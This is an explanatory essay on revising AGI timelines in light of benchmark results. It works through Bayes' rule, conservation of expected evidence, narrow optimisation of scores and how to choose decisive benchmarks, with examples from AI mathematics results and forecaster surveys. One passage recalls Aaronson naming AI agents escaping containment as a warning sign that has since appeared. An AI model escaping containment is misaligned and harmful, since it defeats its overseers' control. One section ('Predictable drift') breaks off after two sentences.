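# Updating AGI timelines on benchmark results, and what makes a benchmark decisive

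## What a forecaster has to decide when AI passes a benchmark

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters often revise their timelines when an AI system scores well on a test or does something that had looked years away. In July 2025, soon after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt asked in a post whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (reprinted in Willison, 2025). On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it. Anyone who had agreed with Litt then had to decide whether to expect AGI sooner too.

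Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, had been unproved since 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner the night before the news at which someone guessed that an AI proof was still several years away. On Metaculus, a website that pools public forecasts, the expected date was about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.) A forecaster who was badly wrong about the theorem may still be roughly right about AGI, depending on what their timeline looked like and what they meant by "AGI".

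### Reading a timeline

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates. The forecaster gives some probability to 2027, some to 2028 and so on, with the remainder for "much later" or "never". People usually summarize the distribution by its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, or by the probability of arrival before a given year, such as "20% before 2029".

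Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) shows how much a median leaves out. The question asks when an AI working independently will settle one of the seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Seventeen forecasters gave a median of December 2035, but they also put 26.5% on a date before 2030, 25% on dates after August 2045, and 7.3% on dates after January 2070. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its AI agents had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a formal check in Lean, a programming language for proofs, backed the result. If a journal publishes a qualifying proof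 before 2030, the median will have been about six years late or more, even though the forecasters gave that outcome a better than one-in-four chance. A forecaster who gave it 26% would then have much less to explain than one who gave it 1%.

A median forecast can also be conditional. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median year for AGI as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Someone who held both beliefs would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their unconditional median would fall some years after 2050.

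Two summaries of one person's views can leave very different impressions. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has a median of 2040 for full automation, but also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts that chance above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the two agreed the gap was not huge, though someone who had heard only Erdil's median would have thought it was.

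### What the timeline is a timeline to

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used an unusually exact definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, measured against 2025 performance. OpenAI's much looser definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

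Suppose a robot learns to fold laundry at human speed, which Erdil expects in 2027. Folding laundry is "economically valuable work", so the robot is a small step towards AGI if OpenAI's phrase is read literally. The panel's definition excludes physical tasks, so a forecaster who uses it could reasonably leave their timeline unchanged.

Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems in his description of it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines that description in detail. The Riemann proof directly satisfies part of it, but counts for less under the panel's definition, which requires AI to excel in *every* non-physical occupation. The arrival date under the panel's definition therefore depends on the occupation where AI lags furthest. Success in mathematics brings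 that date closer only if whatever produced it will also help AI in the occupations where it lags.

Cost matters too. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) estimates that the Navier–Stokes solution took at least about $15 million of computing. OpenAI's wording sets no price limit. The panel's limit is hard to apply here because nobody knows what the equivalent human labour would cost for a problem that people had failed to solve.

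Loose definitions also let two people look at the same system and disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes one such disagreement over Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The writer Dean Ball held that it basically met OpenAI's definition, but Cotra disagreed because it could not yet do useful things such as run a vending machine at a profit. She proposes a more clear-cut target, a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that, with their chips, power plants and robots, could go on making copies of themselves if every human died. A forecaster with that target would care much more about the laundry robot than about prime numbers.

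Some published timelines do not refer to AGI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives separate dates for when AI can take over AI research, when it can automate all white-collar work, and when it has any effect on the physical world. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an "Automated Coder", which arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A coding result could move a forecaster's date for the Automated Coder a year earlier while barely changing their date for AGI.

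### Benchmarks, thresholds and milestones

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. The benchmark's ceiling is the highest achievable score, which may be below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes.

A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark, and it depends heavily on which people take it. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the MMLU benchmark in 2020, they found that non-specialists recruited online scored about 35%, and estimated that experts would score about 90%. An AI that scored 60% was therefore above the non-specialists but far below the estimate for experts. AI has also reached human baselines sooner on newer benchmarks. A talk in the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last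 days* reports that this took about 17 years for benchmarks from 1998 and less time for later ones.

The benchmarks below recur in arguments about timelines.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | Share of right answers; blind guessing gets 25% |
| MATH | Problems from American high-school mathematics competitions | Share of right final answers |
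| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real issues from open-source Python projects | Share of issues for which the AI's code passes the tests |
| FrontierMath | Original problems by mathematicians, up to research level in Tier 4 | Share of right final answers |
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended engineering tasks in machine learning | Result compared with that of human experts |
| ARC-AGI | Puzzles whose rule the solver must infer from a few examples; later editions are harder | In the original edition, share of puzzles solved |
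| IMO, used as a test | Six proof problems a year, for school pupils | Points out of 42; the cut-off for gold varies by year |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks, with the time a human expert needs for each | Length of task at which the AI succeeds at a stated rate |

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks AI can complete at a stated success rate, and the choice of rate makes a large difference. In late 2025, Redwood Research extended METR's trend and projected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks. It would then be fair to describe the same systems as able to do either two days' work or a morning's work.

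None of these tests comes with a score at which AGI becomes likelier, so the forecaster has to choose one. A threshold is the score at which the forecaster will count a result as reached. A milestone is a full statement that must turn out either true or false, such as "an AI scores 80% on this benchmark by the end of 2027". It can also be a feat with no score, such as a proof or a published paper.

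With feats, the wording of the question can matter more than the achievement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040, and the panel's medians for 2030 were only about 20%. But the question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute has recognised the solution. Under that institute's rules, the solution must be published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the waiting period alone pushed his estimate for 2027 down to 2%. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, so that solution cannot meet the panel's milestone before late 2028.

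### Two views of a passed test

Many people think milestones exist to stop us from explaining progress away. The computer scientist Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, even sceptical colleagues would name warning signs that ought to alarm everyone, such as AI agents escaping containment or AI solving the Millennium Problems. Aaronson says those signs have appeared, and many of the same people now demand different ones. Aaronson calls this a "neverending shell game" and proposes asking whether the people who set a milestone would have found the news momentous if they had heard it back then. If so, they should update now, whatever reasons for doubt they have since thought of.

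A forecaster might worry that AI companies publicise whichever famous problems turn out to be easy for their systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, grants in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that this was a reasonable question about earlier results. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as the warning sign more often than any other problem. He also expects methods that make AI very good at anything one can definitely test to work on AI research too. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had long stressed what AI models lack, came to a similar view even before the Riemann proof. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) moves his forecast for superintelligence from "at least the better part of a decade" away to 2030 or earlier, largely because of AI's results in mathematics.

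The opposing view is that a passed test often shows only that the test was easier than it looked. We judge how hard a feat is by what it would take a person to do it. A person who proves a great theorem can almost certainly also learn a new job, remember last month's work and notice when a project has gone wrong, so the proof is good evidence of those abilities. It may be no evidence of them in a machine that reached the theorem by another route. Chess and Go are the standard precedents, since people once saw both as showcases of human intellect. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997 but could do almost nothing except play chess. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) note in *After Math* that a mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes affair compared it to that match.

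Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Litt, who conceded a bet against AI progress. In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, another co-founder of Mechanize, at three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt conceded in the summer of 2026, before any such paper existed, because one seemed sure to come soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt recalls assuming that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, and calls that "definitely not true". Some abilities that had seemed essential arrived sooner than Litt expected, and others proved unnecessary because the models' vast knowledge could substitute for them.

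The same gap appears outside mathematics. Cotra observes that AI agents surpass human experts on one-shot tasks but lag in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, which hurts them on long, open-ended projects. Patel has shortened his timeline, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still says it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work.

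The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that AI is starting to automate proof, but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Problem without those abilities, and so accepts Ord's premise. Both can agree that the problem did not require them. The remaining dispute is whether AGI does, or whether AI that is superb at checkable problems will soon build AI that has them.

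Higher scores alone may not settle a disagreement about AGI timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have a long timeline, if they think the scores are a weak proxy for AGI. It names this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the short-timeline scenario *AI 2027*. If two people expect the same scores, seeing those scores gives neither a reason to move towards the other's view. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) says the wider argument has lasted for a similar reason, which is that no clear evidence has come in to settle it.

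### The order of the work

For benchmark results to inform a timeline, a forecaster has to start before they arrive. The forecaster first uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how far a given result would move the timeline. This helps in choosing a benchmark whose expected scores differ between short and long timelines. The forecaster then writes down the threshold, the definition of AGI and the new probability for each outcome, including failure, which should also count as evidence. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged AGI before 2029 substantially less likely after AI fell short of the very fast progress that had seemed possible for that year, such as an 8-hour time horizon at 50% success. A bet is one way to commit to an update, but it binds only the people who make it. In *I bet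 $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the other party to the wager asked how winning such bets could get anyone to update.

When an AI passes the benchmark, the forecaster first has to check that the score is valid, since the system may have seen the answers in training, or the benchmark may have become too easy to separate one system from another. The forecaster then interprets the result using the record, written beforehand, of what a pass was supposed to mean, and needs a specific reason to depart from it.

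## How much a result should change a timeline

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and researchers are about to test a new AI system on a benchmark. How much a pass should change that 30% depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a pass is if AGI will arrive by 2035, and how likely if it won't. Say these estimates are 0.9 and 0.6. Both are high because AI often passes tests long before it is generally capable, but the first is higher because a pass is more likely if AI is improving fast enough to reach AGI by 2035.

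Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. AGI arrives by 2035 in 300 of them, and the system passes the benchmark in 270 of those. It also passes in 420 of the other 700. A pass therefore leaves 690 futures, 270 of which contain AGI by 2035, so a forecaster should raise the probability from 30% to 39%. A failure leaves 310 futures, 30 of which contain AGI by 2035, so the probability should fall to 10%.

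### Bayes' rule in odds form

The forecaster's *prior*, the probability before the result, is 30%, and the *posterior*, the probability after it, is 39% or 10%. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7.

The evidence enters through the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule is then:

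posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A forecaster might put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30%, and the probability of a pass on a benchmark at 0.9 if AGI arrives by then and 0.6 if it doesn't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds of AGI by 2035 from 3:7 to 4.5:7, or 39%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, which lowers the odds to 0.75:7, or 10%. The forecaster needs both probabilities to update. If a pass were just as probable without AGI by 2035, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change, however impressive the feat.

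People with very different priors can still agree about the likelihoods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out. If both accept a ratio of 1.5 for a benchmark result, a sceptic goes from 5% to 7% and an enthusiast from 70% to 78%, so they disagree about as much as before. Even a large ratio can leave a small probability small. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) give the example of a disease that one person in 15,000 has, and an eye abnormality found in 70% of patients but only 7% of everyone else. The ratio is 10, yet someone with the abnormality has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the disease.

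Nobody can know the likelihoods for AGI the way scientists often can in a designed experiment, because there is no record of past worlds in which AGI did or didn't arrive by a given date. The 0.6 in the example is a guess, and the answer is quite sensitive to it. With a guess of 0.45, a pass would have led to a forecast of 46%, and with 0.75, to 34%. A forecaster who can't choose between those guesses shouldn't report their update to the nearest percentage point.

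### Why the average update is zero

Before the result comes in, the forecaster has a 69% chance of ending up at 39% and a 31% chance of ending up at 10%. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is 30%, which is where the forecaster started.

This holds for any numbers. The futures with a pass contain 270 of the AGI futures, the futures with a failure contain the other 30, and sorting 300 futures into two groups can't change how many there are. In symbols, with the upright bar meaning "given":

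P(AGI) = P(pass) × P(AGI | pass) + P(fail) × P(AGI | fail)

Each product is the probability that both things happen, so the right-hand side is 0.27 + 0.03. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after seeing the evidence. Forecasters now call this rule conservation of expected evidence, after the title of Yudkowsky (2007).

The chance of a pass times the rise it would cause must equal the chance of a failure times the fall it would cause. Here, 0.69 × 9.1 points and 0.31 × 20.3 points both come to 6.3 points. The forecaster will probably see a small rise, but could see a large fall.

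A forecaster therefore can't coherently plan to shorten their timeline after a pass and leave it alone after a failure. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because they believed witches pretend to be virtuous. A forecaster who treats a pass as a sign that AGI is near and a failure as a sign that the test was unfair makes a similar mistake. A pass can carry information about AGI only if a failure would too.

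### A pass that everyone expected

On an easier benchmark, a system might have a 0.98 probability of passing if AGI arrives by 2035 and 0.95 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 1.03, so a pass raises the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 from 30% to only 31%. A failure would cut it to 15%, but the forecaster sees only a 4% chance of one.

A forecaster can check an update without a likelihood ratio, because the posterior after a pass can't exceed the prior divided by the overall probability of a pass. For this benchmark that limit is 0.30 ÷ 0.96, so a pass could justify at most about 31%, even if AGI by 2035 guaranteed a pass. Someone who says they fully expected a result but moves from 30% to 45% because of it has made a mistake, perhaps about how much they expected it.

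People commonly seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. A new model that scores a few points higher, as widely forecast, is weak evidence, though it gets a lot of publicity.

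The benchmark scores of 2025 were weak evidence about timelines for many forecasters. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people had predicted the best scores at the end of that year. The median forecast for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected this later. But the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole survey, so neither had much reason to change its timeline.

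A surprising result can change a timeline more than an expected one. Eli Lifland's median forecast was 2060 in 2021, and Lifland then badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. By July 2022 Lifland's median was about 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

### When some passes are not genuine

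So far we have assumed that a system passes only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. But a developer can also raise a score through narrow optimisation, which means training a system for the benchmark's kind of task without a matching gain in general ability. For the first benchmark, we now assume that narrow optimisation turns half of all would-be failures into passes, whether or not AGI is coming by 2035.

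Without narrow optimisation, 310 of the 1,000 futures were failures, 30 with AGI by 2035 and 280 without. With it, half of each group passes, which adds 15 AGI futures and 140 others to the passes. Of the 845 passes, 285 contain AGI by 2035, so a pass now raises the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 to only 34%, rather than 39%. Of the 155 remaining failures, 15 contain AGI by 2035, so a failure still lowers it to 10%.

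A pass is now weaker evidence because some passes come only from narrow optimisation. In 690 futures the pass is genuine, and the probability of AGI by 2035 is still 39%. In another 155 the system would otherwise have failed, and the probability is 10%. A forecaster who sees only the score has to average over both groups. Failures are rarer but just as informative, because every system that still fails would have failed anyway, and narrow optimisation removed the same share of failures from futures with AGI by 2035 as from those without it.

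The likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. In medical testing, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Narrow optimisation raises the true-positive rate only from 0.9 to 0.95, because there were few failures to turn into passes, but raises the false-positive rate from 0.6 to 0.8. The ratio for a pass therefore drops from 1.5 to 1.19. For failures, both rates halve, so the ratio stays at 0.25. If narrow optimisation turned 90% of would-be failures into passes, a pass would change the forecaster's probability by less than one percentage point, while a failure would still lower it to 10%.

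Finding out how the system got its score would move a forecaster's estimate from 34% to either 39% or 10%. The possible drop to 10% is large enough to justify some effort to check.

This conclusion depends on narrow optimisation being equally common whether AGI is near or far off. Suppose instead that it turns half of would-be failures into passes when AGI is far off, but only a fifth when AGI is near, perhaps because developers with rapidly improving systems need it less. The probability that AGI is near is then 33% after a pass and 15% after a failure, so a failure is also weaker evidence than before.

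Failures can also be false. A capable system may fail because the testers set it up badly, or its developer may not disclose a good score. Some respondents in the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected AI companies to under-report results on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, because a high score would bring scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks they gave this too much weight, and the best score was 20 points above the median forecast. When false failures do occur, they make a failure weaker evidence. If a tenth of would-be passes show up as failures, a pass still raises the forecaster's probability to 39%, but a failure lowers it only to 15%.

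### Carrying the update through to a median

Most forecasters report a date, so they need to apply the rule to the whole distribution. The simplest method is to divide the future into periods, estimate how likely a pass would be if AGI arrived in each one, multiply that by the period's prior probability, and rescale the products to add up to 100%.

| AGI arrives | Prior | Probability of a pass | Product | Posterior after a pass |
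|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 36% |
| 2030–2040 | 35% | 0.7 | 0.245 | 39% |
| Later or never | 40% | 0.4 | 0.160 | 25% |

The products add up to 0.63, which is the overall probability of a pass. Dividing each product by 0.63 gives the last column.

The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Under the prior, 25% falls before 2030 and 35% in the following decade. If the forecaster spreads those 35 points evenly over the decade, it takes about seven years to accumulate the 25 points still needed, so the median is about 2037. After a pass, the forecaster needs 14 of the decade's 39 points, which takes a little under four years, so the median moves to about 2034.

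After a failure, the forecaster would give AGI a 7% chance of arriving before 2030, 28% in the following decade and 65% after that. The median would then be later than 2040, and its exact date would depend on how the forecaster spreads the last 65%. If they spread it evenly between 2040 and 2080, the median would be about 2049.

Conservation of expected evidence applies to the probability of AGI by each date, but not to the median date. The two possible medians, weighted by the chances of a pass and a failure, average about 2039, two years later than the current one, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A forecaster can reasonably expect their median to move earlier after most results, provided that the rarer disappointments would push it back much further.

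A result can change the probability of early dates more than that of later ones. In August 2025, after a year without the large jump it had thought plausible, Redwood Research lowered its probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Its probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, so half of the ten points removed from the years before 2029 moved to the next four years. Part of the reason was that steady progress, though slower than a jump, was also evidence against a stall.

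Conservation of expected evidence helps estimate how far the opposite result should have moved the forecast. If the forecaster gave the jump a one-in-four chance at the start of the year, and lowered the forecast by ten points when it didn't happen, then a jump should have raised the forecast by 30 points, from 25% to 55%. A reader who finds 55% too high should conclude either that the fall was too large or that the jump had seemed more likely than one in four.

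### Carlsmith's argument for being alarmed in advance

Many people become more worried about AI each time they try a new model. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much of this worry should have come earlier. The essay is about the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, but its reasoning applies equally to timelines.

Carlsmith imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability in 2023 should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is still years away and feels abstract, so when someone asks, they say 10%. Or they reason it through without much feeling, guess that a scary-smart GPT-6 would put them at 20%, and arrive at 18%. Then the model comes out, about as smart as they had predicted,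 and they jump to 50% even though they have learned almost nothing they didn't already expect.

Such a person could lose money. They expect to put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, so they would agree in advance to accept $30 in that case for a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. If GPT-6 does turn out that way, they will value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

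Carlsmith admits to the same mistake. In a report on AI risk, Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of AI advanced enough to cause one at 65%. Dividing the first by the second implies about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such AI exists. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more worried by then than 8% would justify, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

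A forecaster can check their own timeline the same way. Suppose they are 80% sure that by 2028 AI will reliably complete software projects that take an expert a month. If that happens, they would put the probability of AGI by 2035 at 50%, and if it doesn't, at 10%. Those numbers imply a current probability of 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%), even if the forecaster has been giving a different figure. If 42% seems absurd, at least one of the other three numbers has to change.

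The rule also means that the chance of a probability ever growing to *x* times its present size can't be more than 1 in *x*. A greater chance would make the average future probability higher than the present one, even if the probability fell to zero in every other case. Someone at 5% on AGI by 2035 should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. Large falls can be much more likely. A forecaster at 30% may have an 80% chance of dropping to 15% if they have a 20% chance of rising to 90%.

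One objection is that the future self may be the one who is wrong. Carlsmith grants that a person with a phobia of flying, who knows they will think a crash likely once they are in their seat, shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. But Carlsmith generally trusts the later judgement on AI, because the later self has seen more. I think this is right where the later self has seen what the system can do, and less clearly right where they have only seen a good demonstration. -- 

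### Predictable drift and "just update all the way"

Carlsmith argues that a forecaster who can predict the *direction* of their next update need not make it now. He gives the example of a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper.

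## Choosing a benchmark that separates short timelines from long ones

A forecaster who already expects a result has little to learn from it, so even a famous benchmark can be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Most benchmarks exist to compare AI systems with each other, and a test can do that well without moving anyone's timeline. A *decisive* benchmark is one whose result is much more probable on short timelines than on long ones, or the reverse. Before relying on a benchmark, a forecaster can ask five questions about it:

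- Do people with short and long timelines expect different results?
- Is the result still uncertain?
- Could an AI system pass without the ability that a pass is meant to show?
- How much of the forecaster's definition of AGI does the benchmark cover?
- Will the result come early enough to be useful?

### Two reasons for having a long timeline

Some people have long timelines because they expect AI to improve slowly, and others because they doubt that high benchmark scores bring AGI much closer. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland disagreed on the second point. Epoch AI puts Lifland's median at the time around 2031, while Erdil argued for timelines of several decades.

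Suppose Ana expects AGI around 2030, while Ben and Carla both expect it after 2045. Ben thinks AI progress will be slow. Carla agrees with Ana about future scores but thinks those scores are weak evidence about AGI. A hard new benchmark comes out, and Ana and Carla each give AI an 80% chance of passing it by the end of 2028, while Ben gives it 20%.

An onlooker starts by giving each of the three views a probability of 33%. If AI passes the benchmark, Bayes' rule raises Ana's and Carla's views to 44% each and cuts Ben's to 11%. If AI then passes a second benchmark of the same kind, Ana's and Carla's views each rise to about 48%. Ana's view can never get above 50%, however many of these benchmarks AI passes, because each pass favours Carla's view just as much. A run of passes can therefore make slow progress very unlikely without making short timelines more likely than not.

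The onlooker needs a result that Ana and Carla would bet on differently, and Carla's reasons suggest where to look. Epoch AI notes that the machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench are unusually "clean". They give quick feedback and rarely require anyone to work on several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Carla could expect a superhuman score on RE-Bench and still doubt that AI could run a research project. A measured speed-up in real research might therefore settle her dispute with Ana, but another score of that kind can't.

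### What would move experts and superforecasters

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey designed to find out which results would change people's minds. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold before 2029. They then asked for the same probability assuming AI had reached various levels of skill at AI research.

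The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half the computing power to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The survey defined a threefold speed-up as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so the definition relied on an imagined panel of experts who would judge each model's economic value.

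| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups thought they would learn little from a superhuman score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many of them already expected one by 2027. One participant gave at least a 50% chance to a score of 1.4, roughly the average of the best human scores, but expected some of the gain to come from training to the test. Another doubted that the benchmark captured novelty or open-ended planning, which seemed important for speeding up research.

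METR concluded that the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about a speed-up. The gap between the medians does shrink, from 12 points to 2.5, but almost entirely because the superforecasters more than doubled their probability. The experts hardly changed theirs. They may have expected AI to succeed at such projects anyway, or they may have thought that something else, such as a shortage of computing power, would hold progress back, but the medians alone can't show which.

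The convergence also depends on AI succeeding. If each median were one person's forecast, and both people gave AI a 25% chance of succeeding at the month-long projects, then by conservation of expected evidence a failure would lower the superforecaster from 8% to about 5% and leave the expert at about 20%. The gap would grow from 12 points to 15. The average gap, weighted by the chances of success and failure, would still be 12.

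In general, if two people agree on how likely a result is, they can't expect it to bring their probabilities closer together on average. If a pass would narrow the gap between them, a failure must widen it. They can both expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the result is, which is why the first of the five questions matters so much.

The two groups agreed less under other assumptions. The experts thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups differed even more on how a speed-up would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap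 remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold speed-up. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply AGI, but the superforecasters were split on this, so the same result could have moved the two groups' AGI timelines by very different amounts.

With only 18 participants, these numbers are suggestive at best. METR warns that some of the summary figures are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. Some participants also seem to have understood the definitions differently. The experts weren't typical AI researchers. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a relevant master's degree, and three others had done machine learning research. The pilot is also only weak evidence that longer tasks make better benchmarks, because the month-long projects differ from RE-Bench in more than length.

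### Ranking questions by the value of their answers

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for finding questions that would change people's minds. The method ranks questions by their *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast. A possible answer that would change the forecast a lot adds little to this value if the forecaster is almost sure it won't happen.

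A simple version of this measure is the average size of the update, weighted by the chances of a pass and a failure. The table applies it to three benchmarks for a forecaster who puts a 30% chance on AGI by 2035. The uncertain and easy benchmarks come from the previous section. The spectacular feat has a 5% chance of happening if AGI arrives by 2035 and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't.

| Benchmark | Chance of a pass | Forecast after a pass | Forecast after a failure | Average update |
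|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 69% | 39% | 10% | 12.6 points |
| Easy | 96% | 31% | 15% | 1.3 points |
| Spectacular feat | 1.6% | 96% | 29% | 2.1 points |

The feat would nearly convince the forecaster that AGI was coming by 2035, but the uncertain benchmark is about six times as valuable.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a different question, whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some of these events depended on earlier ones, which formed the branches of the trees. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters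 then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 the ratio was eleven, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

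Even the most valuable question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response, scored only 6.34% of the maximum possible value of information. A question about revenue from deep learning scored 1.68%. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor's bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test scored 0.27%, and a popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. Popular questions are often about things that matter in themselves, but that doesn't make them good indicators of something else.

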